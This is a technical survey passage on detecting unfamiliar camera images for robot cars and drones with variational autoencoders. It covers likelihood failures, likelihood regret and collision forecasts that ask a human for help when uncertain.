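*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) presents a VAE for a full-sized car that both detects unfamiliar images and outputs a steering command instead of a collision forecast. The team drove a Toyota Prius around the Boston area for about four hours, then used three quarters of the data for training and the rest for testing.

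The encoder takes a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, or 39,600 numbers, and outputs a mean and a spread for each of 25 latent variables. One variable is trained to match the curvature of the path that the human driver took, so the car can use it as a steering command. The other 24 can represent whatever helps the decoder rebuild the image. Amini and colleagues varied them one at a time and found that some corresponded to lane markings, weather and surrounding vehicles. Training the network to rebuild images as well as steer made its steering slightly less accurate. The steering loss on validation images was about 4.4, against 3.8 for an ordinary steering network, a difference that Amini and colleagues equate to 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel.

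To score an image, the car draws 20 values of z from the encoder's distribution and decodes each one. For every pixel p, it calculates the mean m_p and the standard deviation s_p of the 20 reconstructions. The novelty score is the average over all pixels of

|x_p − m_p| / s_p

A pixel that is off by 10 brightness levels adds 5 to the score if the reconstructions vary by 2 levels there, and 0.5 if they vary by 20. The score therefore gives most weight to errors where the VAE's uncertainty is low.

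This weighting has a drawback for collision avoidance. Amini and colleagues found that pixel uncertainty was largest around adjacent vehicles, at the horizon and in roadside snow, because 25 latent variables can't encode such details. Dividing by s_p gives errors in these places less weight, so an oddly shaped vehicle may raise the score less than an equally large change in the road surface.

Amini and colleagues trained the network on daytime driving and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The network flagged 97 percent of night images and all images from a camera malfunction that distorted the white balance. The threshold also flags 5 percent of the daytime training images, or about 1.5 per second at the camera's rate of about 30 images per second. These results come from recorded images, and no alarm triggered an intervention on the road. Darkness and colour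 faults change almost every pixel, so much simpler checks of brightness and colour might catch many of these images. Amini and colleagues did not report how much worse the steering became at night.

The novelty score covers the whole image, but the spread of the steering variable specifically warns that the steering prediction may be unreliable. The spread averaged 0.00093 for the images with the best steering predictions and 0.017 for those with the worst. It was also higher in sharp turns, which are rare in the data and leave less of the road ahead in view.

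The VAE can raise false alarms on rare scenes such as sharp turns because few of its training images show them. Amini and colleagues reduced this imbalance by resampling the data. They counted how often each latent variable fell in each range of values, then kept fewer of the images with common values. Each pass through the data used only half of the images, but training reached the same loss in about half as many steps.

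Researchers at Nanyang Technological University used a β-VAE, which multiplies the Kullback-Leibler term by an adjustable factor β, to flag unfamiliar images in real time on a small robot car called a Duckiebot (Duckietown, 2025). The detector therefore doesn't need a large computer.

### Varied roads and similar-looking scenes

Good results in a hallway may not carry over to ordinary roads. Chen and colleagues tested an autoencoder with three hidden layers on images from the Udacity dataset, more than 45,000 pictures taken while driving in Mountain View, California. They used recordings of a model car on an indoor racing track as novel images. With raw images and mean squared error, the autoencoder produced blurred reconstructions of both the streets and the track. Its errors on the familiar streets were so high that they were hard to distinguish from its errors on the track.

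Chen and colleagues gave the autoencoder a map of the pixels that contribute most to a steering network's output, instead of the image itself, so clouds and shop signs mattered less. They made the map with a method called VisualBackProp. They also replaced the mean squared error with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small patches. It is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. In one example, a noisy copy of a picture and a brightened copy had almost the same mean squared error, 91.7 and 90.6, but their similarity indexes were 0.64 and 0.98.

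With both changes, the average similarity between input and reconstruction was about 0.7 for 500 new Mountain View images and almost zero for 500 racing images. The detector classified all the racing images as novel. It also separated noisy street images from clean ones, though less clearly, because the noise left the lane markings partly visible.

Using the steering network's features makes the alarm more relevant to the driving task, but also dependent on that network. If the network does not respond to a stepladder, the map may omit it, and the autoencoder then receives what looks like an empty corridor. Chen and colleagues state that their method tests whether an image resembles the training data, not whether the steering prediction is correct.

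Novel scenes can also look too much like familiar ones. Rausch and colleagues give the example of two similar street images with pedestrians near a crossing, where the car may drive on in one but has to stop in the other. They reproduced the digit test of Richter and Roy and argue that it succeeded because letters are structured very differently from digits. In a harder version, they trained the autoencoder on seven of the ten digits and treated the other three as novel, along with nine letters. An ordinary autoencoder wrongly accepted many more novel images than their own design, which judges a reconstruction by how it affects the monitored system's output. Their full design found every novel image in this test, but handwritten characters are far simpler than traffic scenes.

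### House numbers that score as more familiar than the training photographs

In these cases, the autoencoder fails to tell familiar and unfamiliar images apart. Generative models can also rank unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of things such as trucks, dogs and horses. They then calculated the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to these images than to the training photographs, none of which showed house numbers.

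The comparison uses bits per dimension, the NLL divided by the number of pixel values d and converted from natural logarithms to bits:

BPD = −log p(x) / (d · log 2)

Nalisnick and colleagues first tested Glow, an invertible network that can calculate p(x) exactly. Trained on CIFAR-10, it averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 on images of house numbers, where a lower value means a more likely image. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.07 bits per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Glow therefore assigned a typical house number a likelihood about 2^3,300 times as high as that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

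The result was similar for VAEs and for PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it. Models trained on pictures of clothing assigned higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. Glow models trained on faces or on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of images they were trained on, but a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models left the gap nearly unchanged.

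Xiao and colleagues measured the effect in a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. It averaged 4.12 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 photographs, 3.63 on house numbers, 2.49 on images of a single uniform colour and 5.98 on random noise. These values may actually be in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, because no model can average fewer than 8 bits per value on independent, uniformly random 8-bit values. Converted from nats, 5.98 becomes 8.6 bits, which is above that minimum. The order of the four image types is the same in either unit.

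The raw likelihood detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.161 (0.193 in a larger comparison in the same paper), so it usually ranked the two kinds of image backwards. Reversing the detector's rule would catch most house numbers but miss random noise, which the ordinary rule detects with an AUROC of 1.

The reconstruction error isn't a safe alternative. Xiao and colleagues found that the VAE reconstructed house numbers surprisingly well. A decoder that has learned to combine edges and patches of colour can apparently build objects that were not in its training data.

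The low score for uniform images is particularly worrying for a robot car. When the car is about to hit a blank wall, the wall fills the camera image with nearly one colour, so the NLL could fall just before the crash. McAllister and colleagues used the NLL of a VAE as a baseline in their robot-car experiments. SelfOracle, a monitor for simulated cars, uses the reconstruction error instead.

### Competing explanations

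Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect to low-level image statistics. Images of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average pixel values, but pixel values vary less in the house-number images. The models apparently responded to this difference rather than to the objects in the pictures.

To show why lower variance can raise the likelihood, Nalisnick and colleagues approximate the log-likelihood by a curved surface around the shared average image. Let q be the distribution of the new images and p* that of the training images. The difference in average log-likelihood is then roughly

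E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

The matrix H describes how the log-likelihood curves near the average image, and Σ_q and Σ_p* describe how widely the two sets of images spread. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the log-likelihood decreases away from the average image, the curvature is negative, and the expression is positive when the new images are less spread out than the other set.

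For example, the log-density of a standard bell curve is −x²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the log-density averages −0.5 for data with a variance of 1 and −0.125 for data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25. The less varied data therefore score 0.375 higher per dimension, or 1,152 higher over 3,072 independent dimensions, even though the model fits the more varied data perfectly.

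The measured variances fit this explanation. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for house numbers, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also reduced the variance of both collections by moving their pixels towards mid-grey, and the likelihood rose as predicted. However, their full derivation assumes equal averages and covers only a restricted version of Glow, so it does not directly explain why VAEs behave in the same way.

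Another explanation is based on image complexity. −log₂ p(x) is the number of bits an ideal compression scheme based on the model would need for the image. A smooth image is easy to compress because each pixel resembles its neighbours. A model that has learned this from photographs will need few bits for any smooth image, familiar or not. Complexity and variance often go together, and greying an image reduces both, but a fine black-and-white checkerboard has very high variance and still compresses to very few bits.

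The likelihood can be misleading even when the model is exactly right. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10^95 times as probable as any particular sequence with 900 heads. Yet in practice every sequence has roughly 900 heads, because there are so many such sequences. Information theory calls them the typical set. A run of 1,000 heads would be strong evidence that someone had swapped the coin, but a detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept it. Similarly, a uniform image may have a higher likelihood than typical images despite being very unlike them.

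This suggests flagging images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. Xiao and colleagues note that an explicit test of typicality works only on batches of images. Averaging over a batch reduces random variation, so even a small shift in likelihood can be detected. A car's last few camera images are nearly identical, so averaging over them as a batch would remove much less variation than averaging over independent images.

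A related explanation is that simple images may occupy a region with very little volume, because they have few ways to vary. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that to get a probability from a density, one has to add it up over a region of possible images. If the density in one region is a thousand times as high as in another but the volume is a millionth as large, the total probability is a thousandth as large. A model can therefore give images of house numbers a high density and still almost never generate one.

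Density also depends on how the image encodes brightness, so even a perfect density model can't guarantee detection. Suppose brightness x runs from 0 to 1 and the camera software stores y = x² instead. This stretches some parts of the scale and squeezes others, so the density becomes p(x)/(2x). If the density was 0.5 at x = 0.1 and 1.0 at x = 0.8, it becomes 2.5 and 0.625, and the darker value now has the higher density. A density threshold could therefore flag different images under the two encodings, even though the scenes are the same. Recoding doesn't affect a model that assigns probabilities, rather than densities, to whole-number pixel values, as long as no two values merge, but the coin example still applies.

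These explanations are compatible, but they have different implications for whether a better model would solve the problem. If the problem arose only because models learn pixel statistics instead of objects, a better model could fix it. Xiao and colleagues mention some evidence that the type of model matters. Energy-based models, which score images without a decoder, suffer less from the problem, although their scores for familiar and unfamiliar images still overlap considerably. But the arguments from typical sets and changes of scale apply to any model. Nalisnick and colleagues leave the question open and suggest that the problem may be a fundamental limitation of likelihoods in high dimensions.

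### Likelihood regret

Xiao and colleagues propose a score for VAEs that compares an image with itself. Likelihood regret measures how much better the VAE could fit an image if the encoder were tuned to that image alone. The calculation has four steps:

1. The trained VAE encodes the image and estimates its log-likelihood.
2. With the decoder fixed, an optimiser adjusts the encoder's output to raise L(x), the VAE's training objective, for this one image. It can change all the encoder's weights, for which Xiao and colleagues use 100 steps, or only the means and spreads of the latent variables, for which they use 300.
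3. The VAE estimates the log-likelihood again with the adjusted encoding.
4. The regret is the second estimate minus the first. The detector flags the image if the regret exceeds a threshold, and the original encoder returns for the next image.

The encoder's initial output should already be close to the best one for a familiar image, so the regret is small. The regret should be larger for an unfamiliar image because the encoder wasn't trained on images like it. Suppose the adjustment raises the log-likelihood of a familiar photograph from −9,000 to −8,980 and that of an unfamiliar house number from −8,000 to −7,900. The house number is more likely both before and after the adjustment, but its regret is 100, compared with 20 for the photograph.

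This can work because the log-likelihood is L(x) plus the encoder's error. With the decoder fixed, the log-likelihood of the image can't change, so any rise in L(x) must come from a smaller error. If the calculation uses L(x) for both estimates, the regret is

KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)) − KL(q̂(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

where q̂ is the adjusted encoding. The log-likelihood has cancelled out, and with it the advantage of smooth images. Likelihood regret is therefore a measure of how badly the encoder handles an image. In practice, Xiao and colleagues estimate both likelihoods with their tighter bound, so the cancellation is only approximate.

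The decoder has to stay fixed. When Xiao and colleagues adjusted it along with the encoding, the VAE could fit any single image closely, familiar or not, and the AUROC for house numbers fell to 0.195. Adjusting only the encoding limits how far the fit can improve, because there are few latent variables.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, likelihood regret raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.161 to 0.876. With clothing as the familiar data and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 0.165 to 0.999. The results hardly changed for values of β from 0.1 to 10, but they were somewhat worse for large VAEs. With four times as many channels in each layer, the AUROC for house numbers was 0.79, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. An overfitted encoder is also less accurate on new images of the familiar kind, so their regret rises too.

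The detector has an AUROC of 0.876, and when it is set to catch 80 percent of the house numbers, it also wrongly flags 18 percent of the new CIFAR-10 photographs. The optimisation takes up to 0.3 seconds per image on average, about as long as the likelihood estimate. In that time, a car travelling at 2 metres per second would cover 0.6 metres, and a camera recording 30 images per second would capture nine. Xiao and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable, but they worked with stored images of 32 by 32 pixels, less than half the size of the robot car's images.

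### Other remedies tested on VAEs

Xiao and colleagues compared likelihood regret with other researchers' remedies, some of which were developed for Glow and PixelCNN. One corrects for image complexity by subtracting the compressed image's file size from the NLL. A smooth image has a low NLL but also a small file, so the subtraction lowers its score less and removes its advantage.

Another remedy is to train a second VAE on images with some pixels replaced by random values (20 percent for CIFAR-10). This background model should learn general pixel statistics but little about objects. Subtracting its log-likelihood from the main model's should leave the part that depends on content.

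The third combines the reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's encoding lies from the average encoding of the training images, relative to their usual spread. The AUROCs for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Unfamiliar images | Raw likelihood | Likelihood regret | Complexity correction (PNG) | Background model | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
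| Handwritten digits | 0.008 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.792 | 0.027 |
| House numbers | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.912 | 0.265 | 0.279 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.632 | 0.527 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.641 | 0.447 | 0.576 |
| Random noise | 1 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 1 | 0.983 |
| Uniform colour | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

Likelihood regret is the only score without a severe failure, though it isn't always the best. The complexity correction detects house numbers better and needs no optimisation, but it fails almost completely on noise. A VAE's NLL is only 1.86 per dimension higher for noise than for CIFAR-10 photographs, while the gap is 5.33 for Glow and 6.6 for PixelCNN. Because noise barely compresses, the correction subtracts a large amount from its score, which outweighs the VAE's small gap and makes noise score as familiar. A car could also use the raw likelihood,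 which detects noise perfectly, alongside the complexity correction, but Xiao and colleagues did not test this combination, and a second score would add false positives.

The background model does poorly on house numbers because a VAE doesn't model each pixel closely. Its few latent variables smooth out the background, so the two models differ little. A remedy that works on one kind of generative model may not work on another.

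Ensembles help more when the detector uses how much the likelihood varies between separately trained models instead of the average. Xiao and colleagues cite a method that measures this variation and performs well, but training several generative models takes a lot of computation. Nalisnick and colleagues report that other researchers have included examples of unfamiliar images in a model's training. That reduces the confusion between photographs and house numbers, but engineers must then guess which kinds of unfamiliar images the car will encounter.

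None of the scores in the table works well on scenes or faces. Xiao and colleagues suggest that these images have textures similar to those in CIFAR-10, which makes them hard to distinguish without class labels. A new building seen through the same camera is probably closer to this case than to house numbers or noise. A likelihood regret threshold that catches 80 percent of the LSUN scenes also flags 46 percent of the familiar photographs. With that false alarm rate, a robot like Richter and Roy's would drive at its baseline speed for nearly half of its time in familiar places.

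## Replacing an unfamiliar image with sampled familiar ones

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would stop the car too often, because many unfamiliar images are harmless. McAllister and colleagues call such detectors overly pessimistic. If the ceilings are a new colour, an alarm based on reconstruction error might sound for the whole drive. But the reconstructions may still show the same floor, walls and doors as the camera image, and the collision forecast depends only on those. McAllister and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the error and use the reconstructions. The car samples many familiar-looking versions of the camera image, runs the collision predictor on each one and asks for help if the forecasts indicate danger or differ too much.

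### From an unfamiliar image to familiar ones

Let x* be a camera image from outside the training distribution. If the car could find a familiar image x with the same layout, it could run the collision predictor on x instead. For a car that trained in a city and now drives on a country road, x would show a city street with the same bends and obstacles in the same places.

Replacing an unfamiliar image with a single best guess at its familiar counterpart could be disastrous. McAllister and colleagues give the example of a foreign traffic sign that means stop, where the car will probably crash if its best guess is a familiar sign that means go. They therefore look for a distribution over familiar counterparts, p(x | x*), which should be narrow if one counterpart clearly fits and broad if the image is completely unfamiliar. When the distribution is broad, the forecasts will vary widely and a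 risk-averse planner will drive cautiously.

Engineers can't learn p(x | x*) from examples, because they have no unfamiliar images at training time. McAllister and colleagues derive it from the latent variable z instead. They assume that the same z lies behind both kinds of image. The prior p(z) generates z, p(x | z) turns it into a familiar image, and p(x* | z) turns it into an unfamiliar one. In the corridor, z might describe where the walls are, while the two image distributions differ in the colour of the paint. The derivation is then

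p(x | x*) = ∫ p(x, z | x*) dz

= ∫ p(x | z, x*) p(z | x*) dz

= ∫ p(x | z) p(z | x*) dz

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability. The third drops x* from the first factor, which requires assuming that x and x* are independent given z. So z has to contain everything about the unfamiliar scene that should carry over to the familiar image. If z can't represent a stepladder, the stepladder in x* has no effect on x.

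The remaining unknown is p(z | x*). By Bayes' rule it is proportional to p(x* | z) p(z), but p(x* | z) would be a decoder for places where the car has never been. McAllister and colleagues instead assume that p(z | x*) = p(z | x), so that they can use the ordinary encoder, trained on familiar images, for both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Under this assumption, a green corridor and a white one with the same layout should get the same distribution over z.

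The paper doesn't also assume that the image distributions p(x* | z) and p(x | z) are equal. If they were, averaging each over the prior would give p(x*) = p(x), and the supposedly unfamiliar image would come from the training distribution.

### From familiar images to a collision forecast

The car needs a forecast of the collision outcome y under a steering plan A. Combining the familiar counterparts with the average over plausible weights w gives a triple integral:

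p(y | x*, A) = ∭ p(y | x, A, w) p(w | D) p(x | z) p(z | x*) dw dx dz

The formula can be read from right to left. The encoder produces candidate values of z for the camera image, and the decoder turns each value into a familiar image. The training data D determine which weights are plausible, and the predictor predicts the outcome for each combination of decoded image, plan and weights.

The formula depends on further assumptions. The predictor's only information about the scene is x, so it never receives the original camera image. The plausible weights depend only on D, because the car learns nothing from x* while driving. McAllister and colleagues also assume that the steering plans come from the same distribution in training and in use, since the car's own controller chooses them. This assumption holds in their simulated tests, where a random controller chose the commands. A planner that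 searches for the lowest forecast risk might pick a plan that is rare in the recordings.

No one can solve this integral exactly, so McAllister and colleagues approximate the integration over w with a weight-uncertainty method, such as a bootstrap ensemble or concrete dropout, and the integration over x and z by sampling. Other researchers had already translated images from one domain to another, typically to transfer a robot from simulation to the real world. McAllister and colleagues point out that those methods don't explicitly account for uncertainty about the translation.

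### The algorithm and the intervention rule

The team trains the VAE and the collision predictor separately, on images from familiar places. On the road, the car then does the following for each camera image and plan:

1. The encoder turns the camera image into a mean and a spread for each of the 32 latent variables.
2. The car draws a value of z from this distribution.
3. The decoder turns z into a familiar-looking image.
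4. The car draws a set of weights, for example by picking a member of the ensemble or a dropout mask, and runs the decoded image and the plan through the predictor.
5. After 100 samples, the car calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the predicted times to collision.

The autoencoder and the predictor are both small networks. The encoder has three convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. The layers have 32, 64 and 128 filters of 5 by 5 pixels and move them two pixels at a time, so each layer roughly halves the width and height of the image. The decoder mirrors this structure. The predictor has four convolutional layers with filters of 8 by 8, 4 by 4, 3 by 3 and 3 by 3 pixels, which move four pixels at a time in the first layer and two in the others. A layer of 256 units follows. Its output and the steering plan go into 16 LSTM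 (long short-term memory) layers, which are designed for sequences. Two layers of 16 units then lead to the collision forecasts for the next 16 time steps.

The car asks a human for help if

μ − βσ < 2 seconds

where β sets how cautious it is. With a large β, the car asks more often and drives less on its own, but avoids more crashes. McAllister and colleagues assume that an intervention always prevents the collision. For a predictor with a single set of weights and no VAE, σ is zero, so they subtract an adjustable number of seconds from μ instead.

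The rule penalises disagreement between samples, much like the risk-averse estimate of Kahn and colleagues, but its result is a time in seconds. It also treats disagreement about a distant collision as a danger. If half the samples predict a crash after 2.5 seconds and half after 4, the mean is 3.25 seconds and the standard deviation is 0.75. With β = 2, the result is 3.25 − 2 × 0.75 = 1.75 seconds, so the car asks for help even though no sample predicts a crash within two seconds.

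### How much of the spread comes from the images

A standard identity, the law of total variance, splits σ² into a part from the weights and a part from the images. If T is the predicted time to collision,

σ² = E_x[Var_w(T | x)] + Var_x(E_w[T | x])

The first term measures how much the forecasts for each decoded image vary between sets of weights, averaged over the images. The second measures how much the forecasts vary between images, after averaging each image's forecasts over the sets of weights.

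Suppose the camera shows an unfamiliar object and the car decodes five images. Three show open floor, with an average predicted time of 4.0 seconds, and two show an obstacle, with 1.0 second. For each image, the forecasts from different weights have a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds. The mean is

μ = (3 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.0) / 5 = 2.8 seconds

The part of the variance from the weights is 0.3² = 0.09. The open-floor images lie 1.2 seconds above the mean and the obstacle images 1.8 seconds below it, so the part from the images is

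(3 × 1.2² + 2 × 1.8²) / 5 = 2.16

The total variance is 2.25, so σ is 1.5 seconds, and 96 percent of the variance comes from the images. With β = 1, μ − βσ is 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3 seconds, which triggers a request for help. The mean of 2.8 seconds alone would not have triggered one. If the car had decoded only one image, showing open floor, the result would have been 4.0 − 0.3 = 3.7 seconds, and the car would have driven on.

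In the green corridor, by contrast, all five sampled images might show open floor between white walls. The images then add nothing to the uncertainty, and the car keeps driving even though the camera image is very different from the training data.

The number of samples that must show the obstacle before the car asks for help depends on β. If only one of the five does, the mean is 3.4 seconds and σ is 1.24, so β = 1 gives 2.16 seconds and the car does not ask for help. With the times in this example, the car asks for help once the obstacle appears in about 23 percent of the sampled images if β is 1, or about 8 percent if β is 2. With a small β, the car can therefore miss a real obstacle that only a minority of the samples show.

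The intervention rule uses only the total spread of the predictions, but engineers can use the split between weights and images to decide what to fix. They need more recordings of scenes like the decoded ones if much of the spread comes from the weights. A large spread from the images means that the encoding doesn't determine which familiar scene the camera is looking at. To measure the two parts separately, the car has to run several sets of weights on each decoded image. With only one set of weights, all of the spread comes from the images.

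### The encoder also receives an unfamiliar image

The method keeps unfamiliar images from the predictor by passing them to the encoder, which is also a neural network. The encoder was trained only on familiar images, so its training doesn't determine what it outputs for a green corridor or a ladder. It may assign the wrong z with a small spread, in which case the decoded images will all show the same wrong scene.

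Evidence suggests that a VAE's encoder generalises less well than its decoder, even on familiar kinds of image. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) compares training images with held-out ones for VAEs trained on 50,000 pictures of clothing, and finds that the encoder overfits more than the decoder in every model. *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference* (2022) also attributes most of the overfitting in VAEs to the encoder, and proposes a training objective that makes the encoder generalise better without changing the decoder. Images from a new building are likely to be harder for an encoder than new images of the kind it was trained on.

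McAllister and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may not be robust to out-of-distribution inputs, but report that the uncertainty estimates were still useful in practice. To examine the encodings, they plotted sampled values of z in two dimensions. Most images from the unfamiliar building had values that were rare in training, but few had values that never occurred there. The decoder had therefore learned to turn most of these values into plausible images. This is little evidence that the encoder chose the right values, since it could give an image of a ladder the z of an empty corridor, which the decoder would turn into a plausible image of open floor.

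They also suggest replacing the encoder with another inference method, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves through possible values of z in small random steps and samples more often from those that explain the image well. It would avoid the encoder's errors, but it requires p(x* | z) to measure how well each z explains the image. The car has only p(x | z), the decoder for familiar images, and the derivation relies on these two distributions being different. Because that decoder scores every pixel, the search may favour a z whose decoded image comes closest to the green paint over one that captures the layout.

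Exact inference would not ensure a broad distribution for an unfamiliar image either. Suppose a very simple decoder has one latent variable, z, and 100 pixels, each equal to z plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Exact inference gives z a standard deviation of about 0.1 for every image. If the pixels average 10, which is practically impossible under the prior, z is estimated as 9.9, give or take 0.1. Real decoders are more complicated, but the example shows that an image can be very improbable without making z uncertain.

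A related approach starts from the encoder's output and keeps adjusting it to fit the given image, as likelihood regret does. *Capsule Networks* (2020) tries this on a rotated 2, using a generative model trained on ordinary handwritten digits. The adjustment markedly improves the reconstruction, so the decoder could draw the rotated digit but the encoder had not found the right latent values. The paper leaves the adjustment out of its main results because it is far slower than a single pass through the encoder.

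Better reconstructions could also undermine the method, which relies on the decoded images looking familiar. If the decoder reproduces an unfamiliar image accurately, the predictor again receives an input unlike its training data, and the car can rely only on the uncertainty in the predictor's weights. This could happen even without adjusting the VAE, since VAEs trained on photographs of animals and vehicles can reconstruct images of house numbers well.

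Several encoders might reveal errors that one would hide. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, warn that a single encoder can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs, and one version of their detector trains several complete VAEs. Each VAE m receives a weight w_m, its share of the total likelihood that all of them give the image. The detector then calculates

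1 / Σ w_m²

If five VAEs assign the image the same likelihood, the score is 5. If one assigns it a far higher likelihood than the others do, the score is close to 1 and the detector flags the image. A robot car could similarly draw z from several encoders, and their disagreement would add to the spread of the decoded images. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato didn't test this for collision forecasts. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample the decoder's weights, so their work doesn't test the proposal to sample z.

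### Obstacles that no decoded image contains

The decoder can cause a more dangerous error. If no stepladder appears in the training images, the decoder may be unable to produce one from any value of z, so it has to replace the ladder with something familiar. A chair or a door frame in the same place would still lead to a warning, but open floor would not. If all 100 decoded images show open floor, μ is 4.0 seconds and σ is 0.3 in the earlier example, and the car drives into the ladder. Drawing more samples can't help, because none of them would contain the ladder.

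In this case, the VAE could make the car less safe than using the ensemble alone. Without the VAE, the networks in the ensemble receive the original camera image and might respond to the ladder, or at least make different predictions. But if the VAE first translates the image into an ordinary picture of an empty corridor, they all predict that the way is clear.

McAllister and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out the right things, and base this on the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, describe its aim as an encoding Z that is as informative as possible about a target Y while keeping as little as possible of the input X. In symbols, training maximises

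I(Z, Y) − k·I(X, Z)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and k sets the strength of the compression. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a VAE approximates the special case in which Y is the image itself, k is 1 and the prior is fixed.

McAllister and colleagues conclude that the encoder should drop features that vary little in the training data and that the decoder should replace them with typical ones. If every wall in the recordings is white, for example, the encoder can leave wall colour out of z, and the decoder reconstructs the green wall as white. But stepladders never appear in the recordings, so their presence doesn't vary either, and by the same argument the VAE may remove the ladder. The bottleneck would treat wall colour and the ladder differently only if Y were the collision outcome and the training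 data showed that objects like the ladder cause collisions.

In their simulator, decoded versions of the same unfamiliar image could differ in colour and object type, and at least some could preserve the parts of the scene that matter for avoiding a collision. Their method also gave high uncertainty when unfamiliar traffic cones came into view, so the VAE doesn't always erase a new obstacle. But they state that the method offers no theoretical guarantee, and that they know of no earlier method that offers one for neural networks with image inputs.

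### Retrieving real images instead of generating them

*Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces unfamiliar images with real ones from the training data. These substitutes are certain to be familiar, but the robot still has to choose the right ones. Experiments with a robot arm suggest when a learned measure of similarity picks a useful substitute.

One task was to sweep rubbish in one direction if it was organic and in another if it was recyclable. The robot had trained on crumpled paper and chocolate sweets. Gupta and colleagues compared several ways of choosing substitutes, with ten trials per object or background. When they covered the table with black cloth, retrieval by learned image features still worked well. With new objects (tortilla chips, a napkin and thumb tacks), it succeeded in only 37 percent of trials with features from DINOv2, a large pre-trained vision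 network, and in 33 percent with features from the robot's own network. DINOv2 correctly matched the napkin to the crumpled paper but failed on the other objects. In a harder task, dropping objects into a cup, the robot never succeeded with new objects using either kind of feature.

Gupta and colleagues got better results by asking a person which familiar object the new one corresponds to. The robot retrieves training images in which that familiar object is in a similar place, and groups the movements it would make in response to them. If the movements fall into different groups, the robot asks the person for a more precise description. Otherwise it averages the encodings of the best matches and acts on the result. In both tasks, the success rate with new objects was 76 percentage points higher than the unmodified robot's.

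The robot asks for help when plausible substitutes call for different actions, which is also what makes the image part of σ² large in the car. But the person who answers also corrects the choice of substitutes, which the car's method can't do. The robot asked for help an average of 5.2 times per trial with tortilla chips and 3.8 times with the familiar crumpled paper, so it needed a lot of help even with objects it knew. A car may not have time to wait for an answer. The method also assumes that a familiar behaviour will work for the new object and that the surroundings keep their geometry, but a new building can violate both assumptions.

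### Flying robots that predict from the latent variables

A collision predictor can also read the latent variables directly, without decoding them into images. The forecast then becomes

p(y | x*, A) = ∬ p(y | z, A, w) p(w | D) p(z | x*) dw dz

Predicting collisions directly from z saves computation, because the robot encodes each camera image once and never runs the decoder. It can also preserve an obstacle that z represents but the decoder fails to reproduce, though neither design can recover an obstacle that the encoder has lost. However, the predictor must then handle rare values of z, which the decoder would otherwise turn into plausible images.

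Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology developed this design for drones with depth cameras, which record the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. Changes of colour matter much less in depth images, because a green wall and a white wall at the same distance look almost identical. Depth cameras have other faults, such as missing pixels around thin objects and on shiny or featureless surfaces.

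The drone's predictor is based on ORACLE, which *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (2022) describes. ORACLE processes the depth image directly and estimates weight uncertainty by applying dropout to its image layers. It also accounts for errors in the drone's estimate of its own motion by repeating the forecast for a few carefully chosen states around the estimate. It reuses the output of the image layers for all candidate plans to save time.

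Kulkarni, Nguyen and Alexis (2023), in *Semantically-enhanced Deep Collision Prediction for Autonomous Navigation using Aerial Robots*, replaced ORACLE's image layers with the encoder of a VAE, which compresses a depth image of 270 by 480 pixels (129,600 numbers) into 128 numbers. They trained the VAE on about 66,000 real and simulated images, then kept it fixed while the predictor learned from simulated crashes. So the encoder had trained on real depth images with their gaps, but the predictor had not. The assumption of a shared encoder is therefore better supported here than in the robot car, whose VAE had no images from the new building.

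The drone's predictor uses the VAE to compress the image but discards its uncertainty, because it takes only the mean of each latent variable. If the encoding leaves it uncertain whether a gap is free, the predictor receives a single compromise value and outputs a single forecast, so the variance due to the image is lost. Kulkarni and colleagues also ran their comparison without an ensemble, which left errors in the drone's measured velocity as the only source of uncertainty.

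In their measurements, an ordinary VAE reconstructed large surfaces well but missed thin obstacles such as rods and branches, even when its training data included obstacles of that kind. On simulated images, its squared error on thin obstacles was 89.5, slightly worse than the 82.1 of a simple compression method that keeps only the strongest frequencies in an image.

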